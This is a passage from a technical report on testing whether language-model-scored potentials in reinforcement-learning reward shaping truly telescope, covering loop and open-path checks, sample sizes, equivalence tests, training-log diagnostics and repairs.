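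None of these studies compared the states of an environment, and all of them used models that newer ones have overtaken. Neighbouring states are probably more like the hard set, since one step rarely changes much. Results from one prompt format also can't be applied to another. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines a separate kind of inconsistency, in which a model scores one answer higher but prefers the other in a direct comparison. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-Chat's scores agreed with its comparisons for 78% of the easy pairs and 42% of the hard ones. A loop check on separately scored states would therefore give little information about a program that compares states in pairs.

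### A subgoal that changes between two scores

Two published methods would fail a loop check. The first is the algorithm by Hounwanou and colleagues, because it uses the old subgoal to score the state where the subgoal changes. Their theorem covers any bounded potential Φ(s, g), where g is the subgoal, as long as the state and subgoal together count as one larger state. Bahrpeyma gives the same account of potentials that depend on the current step of a plan.

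On that larger state, a true shaping reward would be γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), with the new subgoal g′ in the first term. The theorem and the algorithm both use γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g) instead. The two are equal until the subgoal changes. If it changes from old to new when the agent arrives in s′ at the end of step t, the sum contains +γᵗ⁺¹Φ(s′, old) from the arrival and −γᵗ⁺¹Φ(s′, new) from the next departure, which leaves

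γᵗ⁺¹[Φ(s′, old) − Φ(s′, new)].

This follows from the printed formulas, though Hounwanou and colleagues don't mention it. The leftover is usually positive when the agent completes a subgoal, because the model should score the state close to 1 for the subgoal just achieved and lower for the next one. The agent in effect gets a bonus for every subgoal on the list.

Some of those subgoals may be irrelevant to the task. On 20 test tasks, plans from Hounwanou and colleagues' planner averaged 8.0 subgoals, of which 5.3 matched nothing in the correct plans. At a bonus of 0.6 each, completing five unnecessary subgoals would earn up to 3, compared with 1 for reaching the goal.

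The algorithm normally moves only forward through its list, so an ordinary loop would never close because the subgoal wouldn't return to its starting value. But the algorithm also queries the planner for new subgoals at regular intervals and after failures, which can bring an old subgoal back. Suppose the agent picks up the key and drops it, and the planner then outputs "pick up the key" again. The scores in this table are invented.

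| | Subgoal: pick up the key | Subgoal: open the door |
|---|---|---|
| Key on the floor | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Key in hand | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Picking up the key gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.49, and dropping it gives 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.301. The discounted total is 0.192, whereas a true potential would give −0.010, so the residual is 0.202. An agent that repeated this loop forever would gain about 10 if the planner responded immediately every time. In practice, the agent would have to wait for the next planning call. With calls 1,000 steps apart, as in the pilot experiment by Hounwanou and colleagues, discounting would make later repetitions almost worthless.

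The open-path test detects the error in a single move. The shaping reward for picking up the key should be 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.104, because the new state is scored 0.4 when the agent leaves it. The reward is 0.49 instead, so the leftover is 0.594. The numerical check that Hounwanou and colleagues ran on their theorem could not have shown this error, because its three-state world has no subgoals.

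### A missing discount factor

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, had language models judge which of two consecutive states was closer to the goal. They used these judgements to train a network that gives each state s a score Φ(s), then rewarded the agent with Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, without the discount factor γ.

Around any loop, these differences add up to exactly zero if nobody discounts them. This is the result that many people would expect, but for γ below 1 it is wrong. In the four-square loop above, the differences are +0.05, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.05. Their discounted total is +0.002 instead of −0.0236, which leaves a residual of 0.0256. To see where it comes from, rewrite the difference as

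Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracket is a true shaping reward. The last term is an extra reward for every state the agent enters, worth 1% of that state's potential at γ = 0.99. If an agent circles the four squares forever, these extra rewards add up to 0.65, about the squares' average potential.

Adding such differences to a task's own reward can change the best policy. One example is the version of the key-and-door world in which the last step succeeds half the time and otherwise ends in a pit, but with the time limit removed. With correct shaping, attempting the last step is worth 0.29 and standing at the open door forever is worth −0.20. Without the γ, the attempt is worth 0.30 and standing still is worth 0.60, so the agent does better by standing still.

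In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the differences were the whole reward, usually apart from a small penalty for every step, rather than an addition to a task reward. With the correct formula and a potential of zero at the end, every policy would have had the same return, so the agent would have had nothing to learn. Their method therefore needs rewards that don't cancel, and it did train successful agents, but calling the scores a potential doesn't make the 1999 guarantee apply. They may have found the penalty for each step "essential" because, without it, an agent loses no reward by walking around a loop that adds up to zero.

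Two other papers explicitly discuss this condition. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* acknowledges that its model-written rewards lack the discount correction and so have no guarantee. *Length Value Model* (2026) uses a potential, and one of its stated assumptions for doing so is that the return and the shaping reward share a discount factor.

### Loops that stay open harmlessly

A loop can also have a large residual when nothing is wrong. Suppose the program scores each state once per visit, and the designer updates the scoring network while the agent walks around the four squares. The starting square scores 0.6 when the agent leaves and 0.7 when it returns. The discounted total is then 0.99⁴ × 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.072 instead of −0.024, a residual of 0.096. The program cancels this gain when the agent next leaves the square, because it then subtracts 0.7 instead of 0.6. The shaping rewards still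 telescope, as Devlin and Kudenko's theorem on changing potentials guarantees.

This could easily happen in a system like Müller and Kudenko's, which keeps retraining its network while the agent learns. One way to recognise such a false alarm is to freeze the scorer and repeat the loop. If the residual disappears, the update caused it. The open-path test doesn't require freezing the scorer, because it compares the total with the scores the program actually used. In this example, the total and the value expected from those scores are both 0.99⁴ × 0.7 − 0.6, so there is no error. If the program still subtracted the old score of 0.6 on departure, the two would differ by 0.096.

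An agent can also walk in circles during training when there is no residual. Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave ten agents with a narrow field of view a correct potential based on the shortest path. Three of them got stuck in loops and never learned to reach the goal. Because the potential was negative, their failed episodes had higher undiscounted totals (2.51–2.77) than successful ones (2.11–2.14), which seemed to explain the loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added 1 to the potential of every state except the final ones, so that standing still gave a small negative reward instead of a small positive one. Two of ten agents still never learned to reach the goal, and the cause remains unknown.

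## How large a discrepancy matters, and how many model calls does it take to find it?

Suppose the checks find an arrival–departure gap of 0.004. Whether that is a problem depends on how much extra return an agent could collect from it and how much more return the best policy earns than the alternatives.

### A limit on the damage

Suppose that the leftover from each step, averaged over the randomness in the model's scores, is never more than δ in either direction. Over a whole episode, the leftovers then add up to at most

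δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

Apart from the usual drop of Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy, shaping can't move any policy's return by more than this. Let J be the return without shaping and J̃ the return with shaping after adding Φ(s₀) back. If π* is the best policy for the task and π̃ the best policy under shaping, then

J(π̃) ≥ J̃(π̃) − δ/(1 − γ) ≥ J̃(π*) − δ/(1 − γ) ≥ J(π*) − 2δ/(1 − γ).

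The middle step holds because π̃ is the best policy under shaping. An agent that learns π̃ therefore loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ). *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) proves the same bound for any two reward functions that differ by at most δ. It uses the bound to justify adding random rewards that break ties between policies but are too small to lower the return much.

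At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, the bound on the loss is 4. Returns in the key-and-door world only range from 0 to 0.98, so this bound doesn't rule out any possible loss. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires a δ below 0.0005.

A time limit helps a little. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) notes that, without discounting, keeping the total error over T steps below ε means keeping the error at each step below ε/T. If the loss must stay below 0.1, each policy's return can change by up to 0.05, which allows an error of 0.001 per step in a 50-step episode.

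### How far ahead is the best policy?

The bound describes the worst case, and a much larger gap can be harmless in the key-and-door world. At the open door, stepping onto the goal earns 1. Waiting a step first earns 0.99b from a gap of b and then 0.99 for the goal, which is better only if b is above 0.0101. A smaller uniform gap does not reduce the agent's return. With a larger one, waiting is better at every step, so the agent never reaches the goal and loses the full return of 0.98. If the gap differs between states in the least favourable way, the threshold falls only slightly, to 0.0097.

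The loss jumps like this because the agent repeats its mistake. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the alternative. A small action gap makes the two actions easy to confuse, but the mistake loses little value. At the open door, the action gap is only 0.01, yet an agent that always waits there loses everything. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) criticises the action gap because it measures only the loss from departing from the best action once, and proposes a *policy gap*, which compares whole policies that choose differently in a state. At the open door, the policy gap is 1.

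Knowing this margin gives a better guarantee. If every other policy is at least m behind the best one, the best policy stays best as long as δ is below m(1 − γ)/2. In a key-and-door world where the agent can waste time only by standing still, a policy that picks one action per state either takes the direct route or never arrives. The margin is then 0.98 and the limit on δ is 0.0049, ten times the earlier figure. But a designer rarely knows the margin before training. It may also be tiny because a second route is only one step longer, in which case taking that route loses little return.

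### How many calls does it take to find a gap?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions. It applies equally well to comparing two scores for the same visit. To detect an average gap of b, the number of arrival–departure pairs should be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + 2σ²)/b².

σ is the noise of a single call, and ω is the standard deviation of the true gap from state to state. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 set the significance level at 5% (the chance of a false alarm when there is no gap) and the power at 80% (the chance of detecting a gap of size b). With call noise of 0.05 and the same gap in every state, finding a gap of 0.02 takes about 98 pairs, or 196 calls. Finding a gap of 0.0005 takes about 157,000 pairs, the same number of calls as 157,000 training steps when each visit is scored twice.

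Pairing each state's arrival and departure scores greatly reduces the number of states needed. Without pairing, an experimenter would compare arrival scores from one set of states with departure scores from another. If the states' true scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, finding the 0.02 gap would then take about 2,550 states in each set.

Extra calls can go towards more states or more repeats per state. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, advises finding out which source of variation dominates before deciding. If the true gap varies between states with a standard deviation of 0.03, one pair from each of 116 states is enough, which takes 232 calls. With five pairs per state, 38 states are enough, but they take 380 calls. New states are therefore better for estimating the average gap, while repeats are better for finding out whether a particular state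 has a gap.

These figures assume that the pairs are independent, but states from one episode often resemble each other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) has a similar problem with paraphrases of one question and resamples whole questions to calculate uncertainty; the experimenter can do the same here with whole episodes. The paper also cites Messing's finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Making up for an error of that size would take about three to six times as many pairs.

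The scale of the potential matters too. Hounwanou and colleagues multiply the model's score by a constant. If that constant is 0.1, a gap of 0.005 in the score is worth only 0.0005 in reward, and finding it takes 1,570 pairs instead of 157,000. However, a smaller constant also gives the agent weaker guidance.

Walking loops doesn't save calls if the gap is the same everywhere. A ten-step loop uses 20 calls. A gap of 0.02 per step adds about 0.2 to the loop's residual, but the noise also grows to a standard deviation of 0.22. The experimenter needs about ten laps, or 200 calls, to detect the gap, compared with 196 calls for separate pairs.

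Walking a loop catches errors that depend on the path. If the agent goes around a loop equally often in each direction, a cyclic preference averages out over the pairs from its visits, however many pairs the experimenter collects. About 25 clockwise laps of a four-step loop, again 200 calls, would reveal a preference that totals 0.08 per lap.

### "No significant difference" is not a pass

Suppose an experimenter collects only 20 pairs and finds an average gap of 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.04. The result is not significant, but the true gap could easily be 0.02 or more. A test of this size would miss a gap of 0.02 about three times in four. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that psychologists often report "no effect" from such results. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found a related problem in 16 claims that a compressed model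 was as good as the original, where no one had stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

The alternative is an *equivalence test*. The experimenter sets a tolerance beforehand, and the program passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside it. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end of the tolerance. The table compares how many pairs it takes to detect a gap of a given size with how many it takes to show that the gap is smaller than that size, again for call noise of 0.05 and 80% power.

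| Gap or tolerance | Pairs to detect a gap this large | Pairs to show the gap is smaller, if it is really zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98 | 107 |
| 0.01 | 392 | 428 |
| 0.005 | 1,570 | 1,713 |
| 0.0005 | 157,000 | 171,000 |

The last column uses Lakens's formula. Singh's formula gives only 77 pairs for a tolerance of 0.02, but it doesn't account for the fact that a sound program can fail at either end of the tolerance. With 77 pairs, a sound program would have a 60% chance of passing instead of 80%. Both formulas are for a true gap of zero. If the true gap is 0.005 and the tolerance is 0.01, the test needs about 1,240 pairs instead of 428.

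The tolerance should come from the task. When researchers have no practical reason to choose a particular limit, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. A shaping program does have such a reason, because a large enough gap can outweigh the task's reward. For the key-and-door world, an upper limit of 0.005 would be sensible, about half the gap at which waiting becomes worthwhile. The lower limit can be looser, since a negative gap would have to reach about −0.5 before a pit one step from the start looked better than the goal three steps away.

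A small pilot can show whether the test is feasible. Zhu and Zhang set their repeatability standards without one, and estimate that a pilot using about 2% of their calls would have shown that neither standard could be met. They now recommend measuring the noise first, then simulating the test, and adopting it only if a sound scorer would pass at least 90% of the time and a faulty one at most 10%. For shaping, the pilot should determine the number of calls but not the tolerance, because relaxing the tolerance to reduce the number of calls won't make the agent any less likely to exploit a gap.

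A gap can be statistically significant and still be small enough to pass. *NOLLI* (2026), a collection of puzzles in English and Korean, set a tolerance of 10 percentage points for the difference in accuracy between the two languages. Four of 12 models had a significant difference, but none of these exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed. If the confidence interval extends beyond one end of the tolerance, the result may be inconclusive, and more calls could settle it. But adding calls until the program passes would bias the test, so the experimenter should fix the number in advance.

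Someone publishing a scorer for others to use may not know what tolerance those users' tasks require. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) deals with this by reporting the tightest tolerance that the data would pass. For example, with 400 pairs and a measured gap of 0.002, that tolerance would be about 0.008.

### Which states should the test include?

The bound requires the leftover to be small at every step, but the tests above estimate an average over states. If one state in 100 has a gap of 0.05 and the rest have none, the average is only 0.0005, yet an agent that stays in that state forever still collects 4.95. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel in the average, as they do in Singh's data on compressed models. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two models had identical accuracy, they got different questions right.

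A random sample of the states the agent visits shows roughly how much reward it is collecting now. The experimenter should repeat the sampling during training, because an agent that finds a state with extra reward will spend more time there. A second sample should concentrate on states where the agent can stand still or easily return, because it can collect the same gap there repeatedly. A gap of 0.05 in a state that the agent can enter only once per episode adds at most 0.05 to the episode's return. Testing one suspicious state for a gap that large takes only about 16 pairs.

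Bad loops are harder to find because there are so many loops to check. One way to find them is to train a second agent on the shaping rewards alone. With correct shaping, every policy has an expected return of −Φ(s₀), so this agent cannot raise its return by learning. If its average return climbs clearly above that value, the shaping rewards don't cancel, and the agent's most frequent loops show where to look. If the return doesn't climb, that is weaker evidence that the shaping is correct, since the agent may not have explored enough.

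### Correcting for the search

The largest residual found in a search usually overstates the true one. Suppose an experimenter walks 50 four-step loops 25 times each, and the true residual is zero for every loop. The largest average residual will still be about 0.06, and there is a 92% chance that at least one loop will be significant at the 5% level. The same problem arises when comparing many models. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing evaluations, found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models on one leaderboard were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

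The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of loops, so each loop must reach 0.1% instead of 5%. Detecting a residual of 0.08 then takes 54 laps per loop instead of 25, or about 21,600 calls in total. It takes fewer calls to keep the original 25 laps as a first round, then walk only the five loops with the highest residuals again with fresh calls. The second round corrects for only five tests, so 37 laps per loop are enough, and the two rounds together take about 11,500 calls. A loop with a true residual of 0.08 would be among those five more than nine times in ten. The final estimate should use only the second round, because the experimenter chose these loops for their high residuals in the first.

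If every loop must pass an equivalence test, false passes need no correction for the number of loops. When one of the 50 loops really exceeds the tolerance, the program passes only if that loop does, which happens at most 5% of the time. But a sound program has 50 chances to fail, so keeping its chance of passing at 80% with a tolerance of 0.08 per lap takes 63 laps of each loop, instead of the 27 that would be enough for a single loop.

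## What does the gap between shaped and unshaped returns show during training?

Scoring states in pairs and walking loops require extra model calls, and someone has to choose which states to test. A check during training takes less work, because the program already calculates the task rewards and shaping rewards for every episode. The *return gap* is an episode's return with shaping rewards minus its return without them. If the scores form a true potential, theory predicts this gap before training begins.

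### What the gap should be

Both returns come from the same episode, so subtracting one from the other removes the task's rewards and leaves only the discounted shaping rewards. These telescope:

return gap = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the final potential is zero, the gap is −Φ(s₀), which is −0.2 in the key-and-door world. For a given start state, the gap should therefore stay constant throughout training, even as the agent's behaviour changes.

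A plot of the two returns should therefore show parallel curves. Language-model scores usually run from 0 to 1, so the shaped curve should never be above the unshaped one. If it is, some shaping rewards are not cancelling.

When episodes begin in different states, the average gap depends on how often each start state occurs. Yi and Song (2026) prove in *HARNESSMDP* that, for undiscounted episodes of limited length, shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the average potential of the start states. Suppose a designer makes the key-and-door task easier by starting half the episodes with the key already in hand, where the potential is 0.5. The average gap moves from −0.2 to −0.35, although the shaping is still correct. Comparing episodes with the same start state avoids mistaking this change for an error.

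### What to record

For each episode, the log needs both discounted returns, the start state, the number of steps and how the episode ended (success, failure or time limit). It also needs every potential the program used and the version of the scorer that produced it. Arrival and departure scores should have separate entries even if the program is supposed to use one number for both.

The program must log the task's reward before adding anything to it. The implementation by Hounwanou and colleagues adds the shaping reward before the data-collection component reads the reward. This gives the learner consistent rewards, but a logger reading from the same point would record only the sum of the task and shaping rewards.

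The log should also contain each episode's deviation from the expected gap. If D₀ is the score the program subtracted on the first move and the final potential is zero, then

deviation = return gap + D₀ = Σ γᵗ(Aₜ − Dₜ),

where the sum runs over the states between the first and the last. This is the open-path test applied to a whole episode. With once-per-visit scoring, the deviation should be zero apart from rounding in every episode, however noisy the model is, so a single clear exception reveals an error. With twice-per-visit scoring, noise of 0.05 per call gives a wandering agent's deviation a standard deviation of about 0.5. The average over 400 such episodes then has a standard error of 0.025.

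The gap itself also needs monitoring, because the deviation can be zero even when the gap is wrong. This happens if the prompt includes the agent's next action, because episodes that start in the same state with different actions then have different gaps.

Discounting can also hide a fault that appears late in a long episode. Suppose an agent collects an extra 0.02 per step from step 300 to step 400. At γ = 0.99, this adds only 0.06 to the return gap, but discounted from step 300 it is worth about 1.3, more than reaching the goal. Also recording the undiscounted sum of Aₜ − Dₜ would reveal the fault, since that sum is 2.

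### Why a sound potential can look faulty on a dashboard

Training dashboards usually plot undiscounted returns. With a final potential of zero, the gap between those is

raw gap = −Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_{T−1})].

The second term grows with the length of the episode. If every state before the end has a potential of 0.5 and γ is 0.99, each move before the last has a shaping reward of −0.005, and the last has −0.5. Over 400 steps, these rewards add up to about −2.5 without discounting. The discounted gap is −0.5, as it should be.

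As the agent improves and its episodes shorten to 40 steps, the raw gap shrinks to −0.7. The shaped curve on the dashboard therefore climbs 1.8 more than the unshaped one, which looks as if the agent is collecting shaping rewards. With negative potentials the effect reverses, which is why Khabibullaev and Dandekar's failed episodes had higher totals than their successful ones.

The raw gap can also make a faulty program look correct. The table compares a correct program with one that omits γ from the shaping reward. Both use the same constant potential.

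| Program | Raw gap, 400 steps | Raw gap, 40 steps | Discounted gap, 400 steps | Discounted gap, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −2.5 | −0.7 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| γ missing | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.01 | −0.34 |

On a dashboard that plots undiscounted returns, only the faulty program has a perfectly constant gap. Only the discounted returns show that this program favours long episodes. The discounted and undiscounted gaps are the same when γ is 1, as it is in Yi and Song's proof.

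### Endings that leave some potential behind

In the numerical check by Hounwanou and colleagues, the final state kept its potential of 1, so the best policy's gap was −0.19 (0.71 minus 0.90) instead of −1.

They describe this as the expected drop of Φ(s₀) plus a remainder that vanishes, and their table lists only the best policy's value for each potential, so the problem is easy to overlook. The other three possible policies never finish, and their gap is −1. Logging all four would have shown that the gap depends on the policy, because the program was in effect rewarding the agent with 0.81 for finishing. It would also have rewarded the agent for falling into a pit if there had been one beside the start.

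Time limits can have the same effect on the gap because the agent's policy influences which state comes last, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out. Suppose the key-and-door world has a 100-step limit and the program leaves the last potential in place. An agent still at the start when time runs out has a gap of −0.13, and one that has opened the door and stopped there has a gap of +0.09. The average gap therefore rises as the agent learns to open the door, even if it never reaches the goal.

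Some designers let the gap drift on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that with a final potential of zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. Its method keeps the final potentials to speed up learning, which gives up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy. The gap then measures how much the shaping favours near misses.

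Other learners treat a time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of what the agent would have earned afterwards. Shaping already lowers that estimate by Φ(s_T), so the program should keep the last potential, because setting it to zero would subtract Φ(s_T) twice. The logged gap for these episodes should equal γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) instead of −Φ(s₀), which is one reason to record how each episode ended.

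### Changes between the scorer and the learner

Many programs rescale rewards before the learner uses them. Dividing all rewards by the same number shrinks the gap equally for every policy. Subtracting a running average is riskier. If the average reward is −0.005, as it nearly is with the constant potential above, subtracting it gives the agent an extra 0.005 per step, which adds 0.5 to the return of an agent that wanders forever. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task's rewards and the shaping rewards separately when a program normalizes their sum, since normalization can change their relative size.

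Clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range, can break the cancellation. Suppose a program uses twice the model's score as the potential and clips rewards to between −1 and 1. On a four-move loop, the potential rises by 0.4 on each of the first three moves and falls by 1.2 on the last. Clipping reduces the loss to 1, so the agent gains 0.2 per lap, ignoring discounting. This gain would not appear in a log of rewards taken before clipping.

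With a replay buffer, the rewards the agent learns from may also differ from the logged ones, because the log contains the rewards from when the agent acted and the buffer may later hold other values. An experimenter can test this by re-adding the shaping rewards over complete episodes from the buffer. Learners that sum rewards over several steps need the same check. Bahrpeyma warns that mixing versions of the potential within those steps can stop the shaping rewards from telescoping.

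Storing both scores with each move lets the experimenter reconstruct the original shaping reward exactly. But Bahrpeyma stresses that the learner still lacks a steady target, because the buffer mixes moves from many versions of the potential. Rescoring every move with the latest version has the same drawback and also discards the original rewards. He found no controlled study of which problem does more harm.

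Retraining the potential, or switching to a new version of the language model, changes the gap abruptly. If the start state's score rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the shaped return falls by 0.1, and the agent may seem to have lost some of what it learned. The unshaped return does not change, and with once-per-visit scoring the deviation remains zero.

### Reading the pattern

The patterns below refer to discounted returns unless the table says otherwise.

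| Pattern in the log | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The raw gap grows with episode length, and the discounted gap is constant | Discounting alone; nothing is wrong |
| The average deviation grows with the number of steps | An arrival–departure gap, or a missing γ |
| The deviation averages zero but varies more in long episodes | Noisy scores with twice-per-visit scoring |
| The gap depends on how or where the episode ends | A final potential other than zero |
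| The gap depends on the agent's first action | A prompt that includes the action |
| The gap moves for every policy at once, and the deviation stays at zero | New start states, a retrained potential or a new model version |
| The gap is right in the log but wrong in the data the learner uses | Normalization, clipping or a replay buffer |
| The shaped return rises while the unshaped return stays flat | The agent is collecting rewards that don't cancel, unless the start states or the scorer changed |
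| The gap is constant, and the agent learns more slowly than without shaping | A poor but valid potential |

Several causes can affect the gap at once and partly offset each other, so a constant average gap is more convincing if it also holds separately for short episodes, long episodes and each kind of ending.

### A constant gap without a reliable gain

In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained an agent to act as a broker who trades shares over 5,000 steps. The problem already had a mathematical solution, so they could calculate the payoff of optimal trading from any state. They used that payoff as the potential, ignoring a limit on trading speed that rarely mattered.

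This potential is very informative. The shaped reward averages zero for the ideal action and falls with the square of the distance from it, so the agent could in principle judge each action by its immediate reward. Every episode starts in the same state, the final potential is zero and γ is 1, so the shaped and unshaped returns differ by the same constant in every episode. The gap logged during training would therefore be a flat line.

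Wong and Campajola trained five pairs of agents, one with shaping and one without, giving both members of a pair the same initial weights, market movements and settings. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in three of the five pairs. The unshaped agents had plenty of room to improve, since they averaged −7.06 in the main comparison, while the ideal strategy earned 0.13. With only five pairs, the result can't rule out a large benefit or a large loss.

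One possible reason is noise. Shaping increased the standard deviation of the reward per step by about 75%, probably because this potential changes with every random movement of the market. The size of the rewards also matters. When Wong and Campajola multiplied the unshaped rewards by 100, which can't change the best policy, the payoff fell in all five runs, by an average of 29. Müller and Kudenko, cited by Bahrpeyma, found that adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well shaping worked with neural networks. The constant shifts the gap without making it depend on the policy. A flat gap therefore shows that the shaping isn't favouring one policy over another, but it doesn't predict how fast the agent will learn.

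### A rising return without success

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* shows the opposite pattern. A language model wrote reward functions as program code, and one of them gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward in a key-and-door puzzle on an 8 × 8 grid. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. This reward was not meant to be a potential, but a potential with an arrival–departure gap of 0.02 would produce nearly the same incentive and the same curves, with a rising shaped return above a flat unshaped one.

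The study's alarm for this failure warned the language model if, after a short training run, the average shaped return was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. It caught some bad rewards but also raised false alarms. In a test with three runs per setting, removing the alarm increased the success rate on another puzzle from 71% to 100%. On two running and hopping tasks, the program had no definition of success and recorded a rate of zero. Returns were in the thousands on one task and the hundreds on the other, so the alarm went off every time. The language model responded by deleting useful parts of the reward.

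Fixed thresholds have this weakness because an agent can earn legitimate bonuses for partial progress long before it first succeeds. Potential-based shaping allows a sharper test because the expected gap is known. The gap should be −0.2 regardless of success rate, even for an agent that has the key but has never reached the goal. The test also works for tasks without a definition of success, since it uses only the shaped and unshaped returns.

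### Why a run without shaping is still necessary

The return gap covers only the states the agent visits. A loop that gives 0.08 in shaping reward per lap does not affect the logged gap until the agent goes around it. By the time the average gap has clearly risen, the agent may already have learned to repeat the loop instead of doing the task.

Faults are harder to detect when they drive the agent away from the faulty state. Suppose a square on the direct route has an arrival score 0.08 below its departure score, and the ten-step route avoids that square. With shaping, the direct route yields 0.70 and the ten-step route 0.71, so the agent settles on the longer one. Once it stops crossing the faulty square, the gap returns to −0.2 and stays there. The agent succeeds every time with an unshaped return of 0.91, and the recent log contains no sign that 0.98 was possible. The evidence is in the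 early episodes, so the deviations for individual states are worth keeping from the start of training.

The gap can also be constant when the descriptions depend on the agent's route, because their scores can cancel within each episode. These scores can still mislead some learners.

A control run without shaping can reveal these problems by showing what return the agent would otherwise have reached. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, agents that had to cross a strip of lava succeeded 64% of the time without shaping and 38% of the time with rewards that a language model wrote in one attempt. Comparing the shaped agents only with a target success rate would not have shown that the rewards were doing harm.

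The control needs the same amount of training, including any episodes spent on choosing the reward. On the hopping task, agents with repeatedly revised rewards reached a return of 525, but revising the rewards had used 600 extra episodes. A control given the same extra episodes reached 882. The ordinary control, without them, reached 453, which would have suggested a modest benefit from the revised rewards.

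The comparison also takes several runs. Hounwanou and colleagues trained three agents on their key-and-door puzzle without a language model. The average success rate was 28%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 65%, so almost any shaped result would have been compatible with it. Pairing the runs, as Wong and Campajola did, removes some of this variation. The comparison should then use only the unshaped returns of both sets of agents.

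If the shaped agents end with lower returns than the unshaped ones, the potential may be valid but poor, or the shaping may have changed the best policy. Longer training can help separate the two, since an agent with a valid potential can still catch up, while one whose best policy has changed will settle on the wrong policy.

Comparing shaped agents with unshaped ones is less useful when the unshaped agents rarely solve the task. On the 8 × 8 puzzle, unshaped agents succeeded only 2.3% of the time, so a shaped agent could easily do better and still take an unnecessarily long route because of a faulty score.

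For such tasks, an experimenter could adapt a method from *LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026), which trains teams of agents to collect food on a grid. Whenever a language model proposes a change to the shaping, the program copies the current agents and briefly trains each copy under a different version of the shaping, including the current one. It then compares the copies on the task's own reward alone. Adding a copy that trains without shaping would test whether the shaping is holding the agents back. That copy may get worse at first because the agents' estimates of future reward still include the old potential, so the comparison should allow time for those estimates to adjust.

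## What should be done when a check fails?

Most failures have a simple repair, but each repair fixes only one kind of fault. For example, averaging scores over more model calls will not fix a mistake in the code.

| What the checks found | Repair | What the repair leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival and departure scores differ | Score each visit once and reuse the number | Noise from one visit to the next |
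| The same text gets different scores | Store the score under the exact text | Different texts for the same state |
| Scores are too noisy to guide the agent | Average k calls | Bias |
| Rewording changes the score | Write every description from one template | The template's own errors |
| Scores shift over weeks | Pin the model version | The provider may withdraw that version |
| Totals are wrong even with a lookup table | Correct the code | Every fault in the model's scores |
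| The model judges in circles | Train a network that gives each state one number | Wrong or uninformative scores |

### Scoring each visit once

Scoring each state once per visit makes the arrival–departure gap zero, whatever caused it, because the same stored score is used both times. That score must belong to the right visit, so each parallel copy of the environment needs its own, and each episode must begin with a new one. Otherwise the first move of an episode subtracts the score of the previous episode's last state.

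A program that shows the model the old and new states in one prompt can keep only the new state's score and reuse it as the old state's score on the next move. The sum then cancels, but the score may depend on which state came before, and this can mislead a learner that updates one move at a time. Giving each state its own prompt avoids this. If the program instead asks how much progress the last move made, the answer isn't a score for either state, so the program can't reuse it and needs a different design, such as a trained network.

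### Storing, averaging and rewording

Storing each score under the exact text of the request removes repeat noise, because the noise in the first reply becomes a fixed error. It doesn't help with rewording, because "the agent holds the key" and "the key has been collected" get separate entries. If the text includes a step counter, the program will hardly ever find a stored score. The entry should also depend on the subgoal and the model version. When two parallel calls send the same new text, both must use the same reply.

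The first reply becomes permanent, so averaging several calls before storing the result is worthwhile. With k independent calls, this divides the noise variance by k. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, two states whose true scores were 0.02 apart came out in the wrong order 39% of the time. Getting that below 10% takes 21 calls per score.

Averaging reduces noise but not bias. Sunkavalli found that repeating calls made essay scores more stable but not more accurate. With twice-per-visit scoring, averaging could even do harm, because the agent may learn to exploit a gap of 0.02 sooner when there is less noise to obscure it.

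If the rewording check fails, the program should write every description from the state's variables, using one template, a fixed order and one name for each object. The template's errors then cancel. This requires access to the variables. In a text game that reveals the state only through messages, the program can at least query the same things, such as location and inventory, after every move instead of using the last action's message.

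### Keeping the same model

Pinning the model to a dated version stops the large shifts in scores, but pinned versions can become unavailable. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, the provider restricted Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model, and the next 12 test requests all failed. Running an open-weight model on the experimenter's own machine avoids that risk.

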